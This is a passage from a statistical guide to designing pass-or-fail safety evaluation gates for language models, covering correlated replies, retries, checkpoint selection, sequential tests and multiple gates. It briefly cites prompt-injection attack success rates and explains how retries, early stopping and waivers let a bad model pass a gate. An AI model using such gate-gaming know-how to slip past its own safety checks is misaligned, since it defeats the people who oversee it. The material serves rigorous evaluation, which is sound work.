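Miller applied both formulas to results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 texts, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and only 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H. Squaring the ratio gives the design effect, which is about nine for DROP, so its questions gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

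Kaur points out that safety prompts also come in families. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the design effect is 3.4. If AdvBench's 520 harmful prompts were grouped this way, they would be equivalent to about 153 independent prompts. A test with no failures would then give an upper bound of roughly 2% on the failure rate, which is too high to meet a 1% limit.

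Clustered standard errors, like ordinary ones, shrink to zero when there are no failures. For rare harms, testers can instead count each family of related prompts as one trial and use an exact confidence bound, but this requires many more prompts.

### Fixed prompt sets, budgets and temperature

The limit on how much information extra replies can add applies only when the prompts are a sample from a larger population. NIST distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy across all similar questions, and says that each needs its own interval. If a gate concerns only the 500 prompts in the test, the choice of prompts adds no uncertainty. With ρ = 0.5, the 5,000 replies would then estimate the average harm rate as precisely as 10,000 independent trials, because each prompt contributes exactly ten replies, so none is over-represented by chance. The same replies would estimate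 the rate across the larger population only as precisely as about 909 independent trials.

NIST analysed 22 leading models and found that some pairs differed significantly on the fixed set of questions but not in the wider population of questions. A developer releasing a model to the public will usually need the estimate for the wider population, since users will enter prompts that are not in the test. The fixed-set interval suits narrower purposes, such as checking whether an update has changed the model's behaviour on a standard list.

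To estimate results for the wider population of prompts, a fixed number of replies gives the most precise estimate with one reply per prompt. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan that used the same number of calls to ask more questions and, once those ran out, to try different wordings.

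Repeats become worthwhile when new prompts are expensive to write and check. If a new prompt costs c times as much as a reply, the most economical number of replies per prompt is

m = √[ c(1 − ρ) / ρ ]

With ρ = 0.5 and a prompt that costs nine times as much as a reply, this comes to three replies per prompt. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives a similar rule for models that act as graders, in which the best number of items rises as items differ more and falls as repeated calls vary more. Testers don't know these quantities in advance, so they need a pilot run or figures from an earlier test.

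Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove the noise between replies, unless the lower temperature is the one under study. In a true-or-false test where chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, temperature zero makes the model always right or always wrong on each question. The variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4, and extra replies per question can no longer reduce the total variance. Lowering the temperature can also shift the average score, as in Hydari and Iqbal's customer-service example.

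### Naming the quantity

"The harm rate is below 1%" can refer to the average reply, to the chance that at least one of several replies to a prompt is harmful, or to the worst prompt. If a prompt has harm probability p and a user sends it k times, the chance of at least one harmful reply is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Testers get the figure for a whole prompt set by applying this formula to each prompt and averaging the results. Applying it to the average harm rate instead gives too high a value when the harm rate varies between prompts. The table compares two models that both give harmful replies 1% of the time.

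| Quantity | Harm spread evenly over all prompts | 2% of prompts harmful half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average reply | 1% | 1% |
| At least one harmful reply in 10 | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| At least one harmful reply in 100 | 63.4% | 2.0% |
| Worst prompt | 1% | 50% |

Neither model is safer on every measure. An attacker who keeps repeating one fixed request is more likely to succeed against the model with evenly spread harm, but an attacker who has found one of the other model's bad prompts needs only about two attempts.

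The sample size also depends on what the limit applies to. If a 1% limit applies to the chance of at least one harmful reply in ten, each trial is a prompt with ten replies, and a test that allows no harmful replies needs 299 prompts and 2,990 replies. If the limit applies to the worst of 500 prompts, each prompt needs 299 replies with none harmful, or 149,500 replies in total. Even a model with a harm rate of 0.01% on every prompt would almost always fail this second test, so a worst-prompt test needs a higher limit or must allow some failures.

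An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on the number of attempts allowed. *Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Attacks succeeded about 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 4.8% with 100 attempts. Under a 1% limit, the model would pass on the single-attempt figure and fail on the 100-attempt figure. If every attack had exactly a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, 9.5% would succeed within 100 attempts. The reported figure could be lower because success was concentrated in a few attacks, but rounding could also explain it, since a rate of 0.05% per attempt would give about 4.9%.

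Capability tests often report pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, found that these scores are unstable in small samples. They ranked 11 models on mathematics competitions and counted the attempts per question needed for the ranking to settle. On two of the competitions, ranking by pass@k took about 70 and 49 attempts on average, while ranking by average success took about 44 and 27. They recommend a Bayesian interval for the average, though the interval covers only the questions in the test. A capability gate that has to allow for repeated attempts still needs pass@k, and therefore a larger test.

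In red-team tests, a trial can be even larger. Kaur counts a hundred messages from one expert, each adapted to the previous reply, as one trial. To run another, the team has to start again with a different operator or seed and carry nothing over.

### Two rates in the Claude 2 model card

Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 counts replies in one place and prompts in another. According to Kaur, the card reports that Claude 2 gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal in four cases out of 328 held-out prompts. Anthropic had sampled five replies to each prompt at temperature 1, or 1,640 in total.

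The observed rate per prompt is 1.2%, with an exact two-sided 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. The rate per reply also matters because users receive replies, but the card does not report how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful. It reports that in one of the four cases the model gave way in about half of its replies. If a case counted as harmful whenever at least one of its five replies was harmful, between 4 and 20 replies were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.22%. The observed rate per reply could therefore have been above or below a 1% limit.

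The prompt count still gives a cautious one-sided 95% upper bound of about 2.8% under the same assumption, and this also bounds the average failure rate across replies. Both uses of the bound require the 328 prompts to be a fair sample of the population in question. A bound of 2.8% would satisfy a gate with a 3% limit but not one with a 1% limit.

Public accounts did not preserve the distinction between prompts and replies. Gizmodo reported four harmful responses to 328 prompts and did not mention the repeated sampling. Anthropic announced that Claude 2 was twice as good as Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses in an internal evaluation, which could refer to either prompts or replies. Kaur asks developers to state the unit they counted, the number of replies per prompt, and either ρ or the effective sample size.

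### What repeated-sampling studies measured

Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four small models and also examined how many replies testers need to classify a prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen took the most common label among 20 replies as the truth and checked how often smaller samples agreed with it. With four temperatures combined, one reply agreed for 92.5% of the prompts, three for 95.1% and ten for 97.8%. At temperature 1, with five replies as the reference, one reply agreed for 90.3% and three for 94.8%. Larsen recommends at least three replies per prompt for benchmarks and ten or more for deployment decisions.

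This advice is about agreement with a majority label and does not bound the rate of harmful replies. If a prompt draws a harmful reply 30% of the time, its majority label is "refuse". The majority of three replies would be harmful 22% of the time, and the majority of 11 only 8%. More samples make the label more accurate but hide more of the harmful replies. A model that gave harmful replies 30% of the time on every prompt could receive a nearly perfect score. If the pass or fail threshold applies to the average reply, testers have to count every harmful reply.

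Larsen's results also suggest that harmful replies cluster by topic. Requests for copyrighted text drew full compliance 45.9% of the time, and 89.3% of them had unstable labels, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 replies agreed. None of the self-harm prompts had unstable labels, though there were only 15. Larsen sorted the prompts into topics by keyword, so the groups are rough. Still, changing the share of copyright requests in the test could shift the overall rate more than collecting extra replies would.

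The February 2026 study *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* ran four models (GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B) on about 90 prompts from 18 risk categories. Each prompt got 100 replies at temperature zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. In a shorter test with three replies per prompt, also at temperature zero, Gemma scored 0.978 and GPT-OSS 0.989, where 1 is perfect. With 100 replies per prompt, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS 7.8%, counting harmful replies, failures to refuse and gibberish.

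The number of replies cannot explain this contrast, although the study presents it as a risk that shallow testing hides. On the same prompts and settings, the expected share of failures is the same with three replies as with 100. Scoring explains part of the difference, because the short test gave half credit for a failure to refuse. Applying that scoring to the 100-reply results would give Gemma about 0.88 and GPT-OSS about 0.92, still well below their short-test scores. Chance is unlikely to explain gaps that large, so something else, such as the grading, probably differed between the tests.

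The study also reports the share of prompts with no observed failure, which does fall as the number of replies per prompt, k, rises. This happens even if the model stays the same, because each extra reply is another chance to observe a failure.

The 9,000 replies per model also carry less information than 9,000 independent replies would. With 90 prompts and ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size cannot exceed 180. At temperature zero, ρ is probably higher, since Larsen found that Llama gave five identical texts for 73.4% of the prompts at that setting. The study assumes that replies are independent and acknowledges that this may make its uncertainty estimates too optimistic. For its temperature comparison, it computed error bars by resampling whole prompts, which does allow for correlation between replies to the same prompt. In that comparison, GPT-OSS failed about 8% of the time at temperature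 zero and 3% at 0.8, so a lower temperature isn't always safer.

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, April 2026) describes the same method and models. The two papers have the same author and report identical figures from a preliminary run on Gemma, in which failures rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1. They are therefore not independent evidence. The April paper reports about 225 prompts, not 90.

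Broadwater's most useful result for planning a test is that failures were concentrated. With three replies per prompt, 81.7% of the combinations of prompt and model showed no failure, while several prompts failed all three times. Broadwater also reports that most estimates settled after 20 to 50 replies per prompt. By then the noise between replies is small, but the uncertainty from the choice of prompts remains, so a stable estimate can still be far from the failure rate in the wider population of prompts.

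### Rewording, system prompts and training seeds

A test usually presents all its prompts in one format, with one set of instructions. Messing treats this wording as a separate source of variance. Leaving out the terms for temperature and grader, the variance of the average score is

σ²_prompt / N + σ²_wording / V + σ²_prompt×wording / (N·V) + σ²_reply / (N·V·R)

for N prompts, V wordings and R replies to each combination. The third term covers wordings that help on some prompts and hurt on others. With a single wording, V is 1, and the second term stays the same however many prompts or replies testers add. The error bars then shrink around a value that may be specific to that wording.

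The effect of wording varies widely. On MMLU, Messing found that average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. A shift of 1.4 percentage points matters little at that level of accuracy, but it is larger than a 1% limit. Shifts of that size are less likely, however, when the rate is near zero. Messing also cites a 2026 study by Romanou and colleagues, in which changes that preserved the meaning of the input explained nearly half of the variance in performance. In Messing's own safety test, which varied the wording of the grader's instructions, wording contributed little on average, and disagreement between graders mattered far more.

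System prompts, the instructions a developer places before a conversation, can reverse a comparison between models. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* reports how often two of its models acknowledged other points of view. Through the API, the rate was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 45.7% for the older Sonnet 5. On the claude.ai website, where a system prompt asks for even-handedness, it was 60.2% for Sonnet 5.5 and 52.9% for Sonnet 5. If the threshold were the older model's observed rate, Sonnet 5.5 would fail through the API and pass on the website. An average of the two settings would describe neither product, so a developer who offers both needs a separate test for each.

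The seeds in Larsen's study control how a finished model samples its replies. Training also uses seeds, which set the order of the training data, for example, and two training runs with different seeds produce different models. A developer applying a gate to one finished model can ignore this variation, because that is the model they will release. The variation matters when a developer wants to conclude that a training method is safe, or retrains a model and relies on the old result. In those cases, all the replies from one training run form a single group, so even a million replies amount to a sample of one run. None of the three repeated-sampling studies retrained a model, so they give no estimate of how much the harm rate would vary between training runs.

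## What happens if testers stop early, rerun a test or apply many tests?

Every unplanned extra chance to pass raises the false-pass rate. If a gate has a 5% false-pass rate and the developer may retry it twice, a model at the limit passes about 14% of the time. Testers can keep the rate at 5% by planning the extra chances and either making each attempt stricter or using a sequential test, which can stop at any point under fixed rules. Requiring a model to pass many gates does not raise the chance of releasing a bad model above 5%, but it blocks many good ones.

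### Retrying a failed test

Suppose that a model exactly at the limit fails, and the developer runs the whole test again with new replies. The model fails each attempt 95% of the time, so its chance of passing at least one of k independent attempts is

1 − 0.95^k

This is 14.3% for three attempts and 40% for ten. With 14 attempts, the model is more likely than not to pass.

Developers sometimes have good reasons to discard a run, such as a server fault or a broken grader. But if they look for faults only after a failure, the false-pass rate still rises, because they keep lucky passes that had the same faults.

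Developers are most tempted to retry when a gate often stops good models. The test that requires 299 clean replies stops a model with a harm rate of 0.1% about a quarter of the time, so its developer may rightly suspect bad luck. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study of flawed automatic grading in training, describes a similar problem with a gate on the grading itself. The researchers planned to check by hand 24 programs that had passed one set of tests but failed a stricter one. They voided the check after finding that eight of the 24 verdicts depended on the test suites and not on mistakes by the scoring program. They allowed themselves only one run of the replacement check, and it failed too. They then examined every case instead of a sample, and required any future gate to have a published calculation showing at least an 80% chance of passing when the instrument is correct.

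A developer who expects to need retries can divide the 5% among the attempts beforehand, for example 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and 0.625% for the third. For a 1% limit with no failures allowed, the three attempts need 368, 437 and 505 clean trials. If each share is half the previous one, the total never exceeds 5%, however many attempts follow.

The same arithmetic applies when developers retrain a model after it fails. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) treats such a repair as a new attempt, which needs new test data unless the testers planned a valid sequential design. The model may pass a retest on the old prompts because the repair fixed only those prompts.

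### Choosing among checkpoints

Training produces many saved versions of a model, called checkpoints, and a developer may test several and release the one that does best. Suppose that ten checkpoints all have a true harm rate of 2% and that each gets 100 trials. A single checkpoint gives a clean result 13.3% of the time, so the chance that at least one of the ten does so is

1 − (1 − 0.98^100)^10 ≈ 76%

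Together, the ten checkpoints would produce about 20 harmful replies in 1,000, but a report on the selected one would show none.

Zhang and colleagues simulated a search through 100 candidate models, all slightly worse than the gate allowed. When the gate released any candidate that passed a test at the 5% level, it released a bad model in 97.5% of the simulations. Dividing the 5% by the number of candidates (a Bonferroni correction) reduced this to 3.0%. The simulated results were independent, whereas real checkpoints tested on the same prompts would have correlated results. The chance of releasing a bad model without the correction would therefore probably be lower, but the correction works with any correlation.

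With a 1% limit and no failures allowed, the correction raises the requirement from 299 clean trials to 528 for each of ten checkpoints, or 757 for each of 100. Two other methods keep the requirement at 299 for each checkpoint tested. Developers can choose one checkpoint using separate development data, then test only that one on new prompts. Or they can fix an order in advance, test each checkpoint at the 5% level and stop at the first one that fails. The second method releases a bad checkpoint only if the first bad one in the order passes, which happens at most 5% of the time.

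A search also changes the mix of models that reach the gate. Pollanen gives the example of a training run with 500 checkpoints, only ten of which meet the requirement. A checkpoint must pass all 12 benchmarks, each of which wrongly passes a bad checkpoint 30% of the time and wrongly fails a good one 5% of the time. If the benchmarks' errors have a correlation of 0.2, an average of 0.4 bad checkpoints pass, and a checkpoint that passes has a 94% probability of being good. If the correlation is actually 0.4, an average of 4.3 bad checkpoints pass and the probability falls to 62%. These figures don't include the effect of then picking a winner from the checkpoints that pass.

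Developers may also find that no checkpoint passes. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) reports this outcome for a Tamil language model whose developers had fixed their selection rule before the pilot runs. Several checkpoints failed only one item, in which the model accepted a user's false claim that it had earlier called itself Gemma. The developers waived that item and selected one of these checkpoints. The paper discloses the waiver, lists the item as a remaining failure of the released model and warns that the gate results were not independent tests. Readers can judge the exception, but an error rate can no longer be calculated from the original rule.

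### Looking at results before the test is finished

Testers who watch results as they arrive can raise the false-pass rate by extending a test, even if they never restart it. Fixed-size tests for a 1% limit require no failures in 299 trials, at most one in 473 or at most two in 628. If a tester extends the first test to 473 trials after seeing one failure, the chance that a model at the limit passes rises from 5.0% to 7.6%. If the tester is also willing to continue to 628 trials after a second failure, the chance rises to 9.3%.

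This inflation has no ceiling. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) notes that a tester who keeps checking an ordinary p-value, the usual measure of statistical significance, is certain to get a significant result eventually, even if the null hypothesis is true. A model at the limit would therefore eventually pass the gate.

Stopping early to fail a model is harmless. If the test allows no failures, testers can stop at the first harmful reply because later replies can't change the verdict. Testers need to correct only for early or extra chances to pass.

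Testers can plan such opportunities. For example, a gate with a 1% limit could pass a model after 368 clean trials. If there is exactly one failure among the 368, testing continues to 497 trials, and the model passes if there are no more failures. For a model at the limit, the chance of passing is

0.99^368 + 368 · 0.01 · 0.99^496 = 2.476% + 2.517% = 4.993%

A model with a harm rate of 0.1% passes about 92% of the time, the same as in the fixed test of 473 trials. If testers stop at the second failure, testing it takes about 390 trials on average.

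This is a small example of a group sequential test, a design medical researchers use to check clinical trials partway through. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI evaluation with Pocock's method, which uses the same stricter significance threshold each time the results are checked. Testing can stop when, for example, a score is clearly above or below a threshold, or when the test is unlikely to find a useful difference. On a public leaderboard of 206 models that process images and text, stopping once a score was known to within 2.5 points cut the cost of testing by 80%.

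That precision is far too coarse for a 1% limit. The method also relies on a normal approximation and requires testers to fix the number of looks in advance. For rare harms, testers should compute the exact chance of passing, as in the two-stage example.

### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced a test that can reach a verdict after any single trial. The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) works as follows for a gate with a 1% limit:

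1. Testers choose an unacceptable harm rate, here 1%, and an acceptable one, here 0.1%. They also choose a false-pass rate for the first and a false-stop rate for the second, here 5% each.
2. They start with a ratio of 1, which measures how much more probable the results are at 0.1% than at 1%. Each clean reply multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. Each harmful reply multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1.
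3. They pass the model if the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19, stop it if the ratio falls to 0.05/0.95 = 1/19, and otherwise collect another reply.

If every reply is clean, the number needed to pass is

ln(19) / ln(0.999/0.99) = 2.944 / 0.00905 ≈ 325.4

so the model passes after 326 trials. A harmful reply divides the ratio by ten, and it takes about ln(10) / 0.00905 ≈ 254 clean replies to make up for it.

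| Harmful replies so far | Clean replies needed to pass | The latest harmful reply stops the model if it follows at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 326 | – |
| 1 | 580 | (never stops it) |
| 2 | 835 | 183 clean replies |
| 3 | 1,089 | 437 clean replies |

Wald's boundaries meet the two error targets only approximately, as the US Census Bureau report *Exact Calculations for Sequential Tests Based on Bernoulli Trials* points out. In this example, the false-pass rate is about 5.1% when the true rate of harmful replies is 1%. Raising the upper boundary from 19 to 20 guarantees a false-pass rate of at most 5%, and a run with no harmful replies then takes 332 trials to pass. When the true rate is 0.1%, the false-stop rate is only about 2.3%, because a harmful reply usually pushes the ratio well past the lower boundary.

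The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) takes about 415 trials on average for a model with a harm rate of 0.1%. The fixed-size test with nearly the same error rates uses 628 trials and allows two failures, so the SPRT takes about a third fewer. For a model with a harm rate of 1%, the SPRT takes about 247 trials on average, against about 290 for the fixed-size test if testers end it at the third failure. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same or lower error rates needs fewer trials on average at either of the two chosen harm rates.

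The SPRT guarantees no error rate for models with harm rates between the two it compares. At a harm rate of about 0.4%, the ratio has no steady tendency to rise or fall, so the test takes more than 500 trials on average. The model passes slightly more than half the time. Because a single test can run much longer than average, testers may want to cap the number of trials. The international standards body ISO (2017) includes such caps in its sequential sampling plans for industry. If testers fail every model that reaches the cap without a decision, the cap cannot raise the false-pass rate.

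In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) to capability gates. They report that when the capability is absent, the SPRT needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed-size test. They also conclude that several widely cited evaluations reporting no dangerous capability had too little statistical power at the thresholds their policy claims implied.

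A model that never succeeds at the dangerous task always passes the SPRT above after 326 trials. That is 48% fewer trials than the 628-trial test, but 27 more than the shortest test, which allows no successes. The extra trials are worth running if the developer also wants to pass models that occasionally succeed, at a rate well below the limit.

Bhardwaj reports a 78% saving for AI agents across three scenarios, but expects about 50% in the cost estimates. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten evaluations, explains that savings from sequential methods depend on how difficult the decision is. An agent far from the threshold gets a verdict sooner than one close to it.

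*Sequential Probability Ratio Test using Z-Statistics (SPRT-z)* (2026) adapts Wald's method to online experiments. It states that checking the results more often doesn't weaken the SPRT's false-positive guarantee, although stopping before the test reaches a boundary can reduce its power. The paper's version uses a normal approximation to save computation, but a pass-or-fail test on yes-or-no outcomes doesn't need one because the exact ratio takes only one multiplication per reply.

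### Tests that stay valid whenever they stop

E-values give testers more freedom than a fixed pair of boundaries does. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes an e-value as a bettor's winnings from betting against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if that hypothesis is true.

For a gate with limit L, the null hypothesis is that the harm rate is at least L. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and bets on a lower rate q. A clean reply multiplies the stake by (1 − q)/(1 − L), and a harmful one multiplies it by q/L. If the true rate is exactly L, the average multiplier is

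(1 − L) · (1 − q)/(1 − L) + L · q/L = 1

so the game is fair. If the true rate is higher, harmful replies are more common and the tester loses money on average. A result called Ville's inequality then says that the stake has at most a probability α of ever reaching 1/α. A tester can pass the model as soon as the stake reaches 20, with a false-pass rate of at most 5%, after looking as often as desired. A running e-value of this kind is called an e-process.

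The cost depends on the bet. For a 1% limit:

| Rate the tester bets on | Clean trials needed to pass | Extra clean trials after each harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 299 | (the stake is lost) |
| 0.1% | 332 | 254 |
| 0.2% | 373 | 200 |
| 0.5% | 595 | 138 |

Betting on a harmful-reply rate of 0% reproduces the test that allows no failures. Betting on 0.1% adds 33 trials to a run with no harmful replies, but the stake can recover after a harmful reply. A model with a true rate of 0.1% then always passes eventually, after about 445 trials on average. With the same bet, a model with a true rate of 0.5% passes only about half the time, however long testing continues. If the tester bets on 0.5% instead, that model eventually passes after about 1,940 trials on average, close to the 2,000 that a fixed-size test needs for 80% power.

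A tester who doesn't want to commit to one rate can divide the starting stake evenly over all rates from 0% to 1%. A run with no failures then needs 449 trials to pass. The tester has to place each bet before seeing the reply that settles it. They can change the bet for future replies but can't go back and change it for replies they have already seen.

A confidence sequence turns these bets into a range of plausible rates. For each candidate rate, the tester runs a separate game and keeps the rate in the range while that game's stake is below 1/α. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) defines the guarantee as a probability of at most α that the range ever excludes the true rate, at any sample size. An ordinary confidence interval has this guarantee only at one sample size chosen beforehand. In exchange, the range is wider. After 299 clean trials,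 the ordinary upper bound is 1.0%, while a confidence sequence with evenly divided stakes gives about 1.5%.

*When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) compared always-valid rules with improvised ones for a related decision, whether a system that generates and checks its own answers should release one. On tasks the system could not solve, a rule based on the model's confidence released an answer 77% of the time, and a rule that waited for the pass rate to settle did so 23% of the time. An always-valid rule set to a 10% error rate released no answers on those tasks, but it also withheld answers on 23% of the tasks the system could solve.

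E-processes can also handle tests in which each result influences the next prompt. Zhou and colleagues study auditors who search for a weak spot, defined as a large enough group of inputs on which the system performs below a threshold. One e-process tests the claim that no weak spot exists, and a large value shows that the auditor has found one. Another tests the claim that the auditor's strategy will eventually find one, and a large value means the system has passed this particular audit. In some experiments, 20 observations were enough to reach a conclusion.

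Passing such an audit shows that the system has no weak spots only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any that exist. Testers also cannot use the audit to estimate the average harm rate, because the auditor deliberately chose difficult cases.

### Sending new samples where they help most

Sequential methods can also decide which prompt to sample next. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, keep a separate estimate for each prompt in a fixed set. With a beta prior, the distribution for a prompt's pass rate after r passes in n replies is again a beta distribution:

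Beta(a + r, b + n − r)

Here a and b describe the prior. The tester wants to know how many prompts have a pass rate above a threshold, such as how many harmful requests the model refuses at least 95% of the time. Before each new reply, the method calculates which prompt is expected to reduce the uncertainty about that number the most, and samples it. If the threshold is 50% and the model has refused a prompt 40 times out of 40, the method stops sampling that prompt, because another refusal would add almost no information.

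This took 43% to 44% fewer replies than sampling every prompt equally on two agent benchmarks, and over 50% fewer on MT-Bench, a conversation test. On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, it saved 54% to 84% of replies at thresholds of 80% or lower, but almost none at a threshold of 95%. The model refused most of these requests nearly every time, and it takes many replies to confirm that each refusal rate is above 95%, so the adaptive and equal plans divided their replies among the requests in much the same way.

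The JailbreakBench result is a reason for caution with safety gates, which usually set strict thresholds for behaviour that rarely fails. The method also treats the prompts as a fixed, independent set, so it gives no estimate for prompts outside the set. Because it collects more replies for uncertain prompts, testers have to average the prompts' separate estimates instead of dividing all the harmful replies by the total number of replies.

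Hsu and Shekhar use earlier models' results to predict which questions will be most informative about a new model. In several of their experiments, choosing questions uniformly at random worked as well as or better than the more elaborate rules. Their confidence sequences narrowed more slowly when the predictions were poor or when sampling concentrated heavily on a few questions. Uniform sampling is a reasonable starting point for a gate with few failures to learn from.

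The UK AI Security Institute's optstop tool stops sampling a prompt or task once its estimate is precise enough. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) tested the tool on nine evaluations of about 2,000 trials each. It would have removed 57% to 97% of the trials, changing scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. When measured performance is below 1%, the tool multiplies the width of its interval by five before deciding whether to stop, because the data may not yet include a rare success. The lowest score in the nine evaluations was about 5%, so they did not trigger this safeguard, which Pilditch examined separately.

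Pilditch justifies stopping without a correction by the Bayesian principle that the conclusion depends on the data and the prior but not on the reason for stopping. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* notes that Bayesian methods are immune to stopping rules only under specific conditions. For the 1% gate, the Bayesian bound with a uniform prior is almost identical to the exact bound, so a tester who used the Bayesian bound and extended the test after each of the first two failures would also pass a model at the limit about 9% of the time. In one of Pilditch's simulations, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. Pilditch presents the tool as a way to reach a chosen precision, and a gate that needs a fixed false-pass rate should use an e-process or an SPRT instead.

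### Requiring a model to pass several gates

A developer may have separate gates for fraud, weapons, self-harm and other risks, each with its own limit. If a model must pass every gate and each gate has a false-pass rate of at most 5%, a model that violates one or more limits has at most a 5% chance of being released. This is because it must pass the gate for a limit it violates, which happens at most 5% of the time, and having to pass the other gates as well cannot make release more likely.

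Zhang and colleagues give this proof under its standard name, the intersection–union test. The proof holds for any number of gates and any correlation between them, so the developer does not have to make each gate stricter.

The chance of wrongly stopping a safe model grows with the number of tests it must pass. If a safe model must pass 20 independent tests and has a 5% chance of failing each, it has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of passing them all. In one of Pollanen's examples, a correlation of 0.3 between the tests raises this to 56%, because a model that passes one test is more likely to pass the others.

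The simplest gates do much worse. Suppose a model's true rate is 0.1% for every harm, and it faces 20 gates, each with a 1% limit and its own independent test.

| Test at each gate | Total trials | Chance that the model passes all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No failures in 299 | 5,980 | 0.3% |
| At most 2 failures in 628 | 12,560 | 59% |
| At most 5 failures in 1,049 | 20,980 | 98% |

With the first test, a developer would almost never release a model that is ten times better than every limit. The developer would then be under pressure to retry or waive gates, and doing either removes their protection.

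Pollanen considers letting a model fail some tests. With 20 independent tests, the error rates from the checkpoint example and 100 bad models for every good one, requiring 15 passes is strict enough that 99% of the models cleared are good, and nearly all the good models are cleared. This works only when the tests are noisy measures of a single requirement, because a good result on fraud cannot make up for a failure on weapons.

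Testers need to correct for multiple tests when one success among several is enough for a decision or a claim. This applies when a developer can choose any checkpoint that passes, or publishes a list of dangerous capabilities that a model lacks and wants at most a 5% chance that anything on the list is wrong. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose Bonferroni and Simes corrections for evaluating several capabilities. With Bonferroni, each of 20 capabilities is tested at an error rate of 0.25%, and a clean result needs 597 trials instead of 299 to support a 1% limit.

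The Simes test sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and rejects the hypothesis that the model is over every limit if, for any i, the i-th smallest is at most i · α/m. If two capabilities both have p-values of 0.04 and α is 0.05, Simes rejects because the second p-value is below 0.05, while Bonferroni rejects nothing because both exceed 0.025. The Simes test needs independent results or certain kinds of positive correlation, whereas Bonferroni works with any correlation. A Simes rejection shows only that the model is under at least one limit, without identifying which, so the test cannot replace a rule that the model must pass every gate.

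### Comparing a model with its predecessor

Some gates require a new model to be no worse than the old one. No finite test can rule out a tiny decline, so the developer has to choose a margin, the largest decline that is acceptable. The new model then passes a non-inferiority test only if there is enough evidence to reject the hypothesis that the decline is at least as large as the margin.

A common alternative is to block the new model only if the test finds a statistically significant decline. Zhang and colleagues compare the two rules for a model whose true score has fallen by 0.20, with a non-inferiority margin of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.10. The model would be released 56% of the time under the "no significant decline" rule and 0.08% of the time under the non-inferiority rule.

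They also simulated an update that had to be no more than 0.02 worse than the old model on each of several groups of 512 test items. The update was better on every group except one, where it was 0.022 worse.

| Rule | Bad update released, 1 group | 8 groups | 32 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed decline within the margin | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| No significant decline, with Bonferroni | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
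| Non-inferiority on every group | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

A Bonferroni correction makes the second rule worse because it requires stronger evidence to declare harm in any group. The more groups the developer checks, the easier it is for a bad update to pass.

Testers can save many trials by giving both models the same prompts. If ψ is the share of prompts on which the two verdicts differ, and the models have the same true harm rate, the approximate number of prompts needed for a margin m is

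n ≈ (z_α + z_power)² · ψ / m²

Suppose both models have a harm rate of 5%, the margin is one percentage point, the false-pass rate is 5% and the power is 80%. If the models fail independently, they disagree on 9.5% of prompts (ψ) and the test needs about 5,870 prompts. If they mostly fail on the same prompts and disagree on only 3%, it needs about 1,860. Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed. The formula uses a normal approximation, which is unreliable when the models disagree on only a few prompts.

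Zhang and colleagues mainly use a bound that avoids this approximation and assumes only that scores lie in a known range. By their formula, about 180,000 prompts would be enough for the same margin and power. In an experiment with small networks that recognise handwritten digits, they used 35 to 37 test images per digit and a margin of 0.03. With 36 images, a new network had to score about 38 percentage points higher than the old one on every digit to pass. All five updates failed, and the procedure kept the old network. In a follow-up, further training improved average accuracy, but every candidate the procedure proposed still failed.

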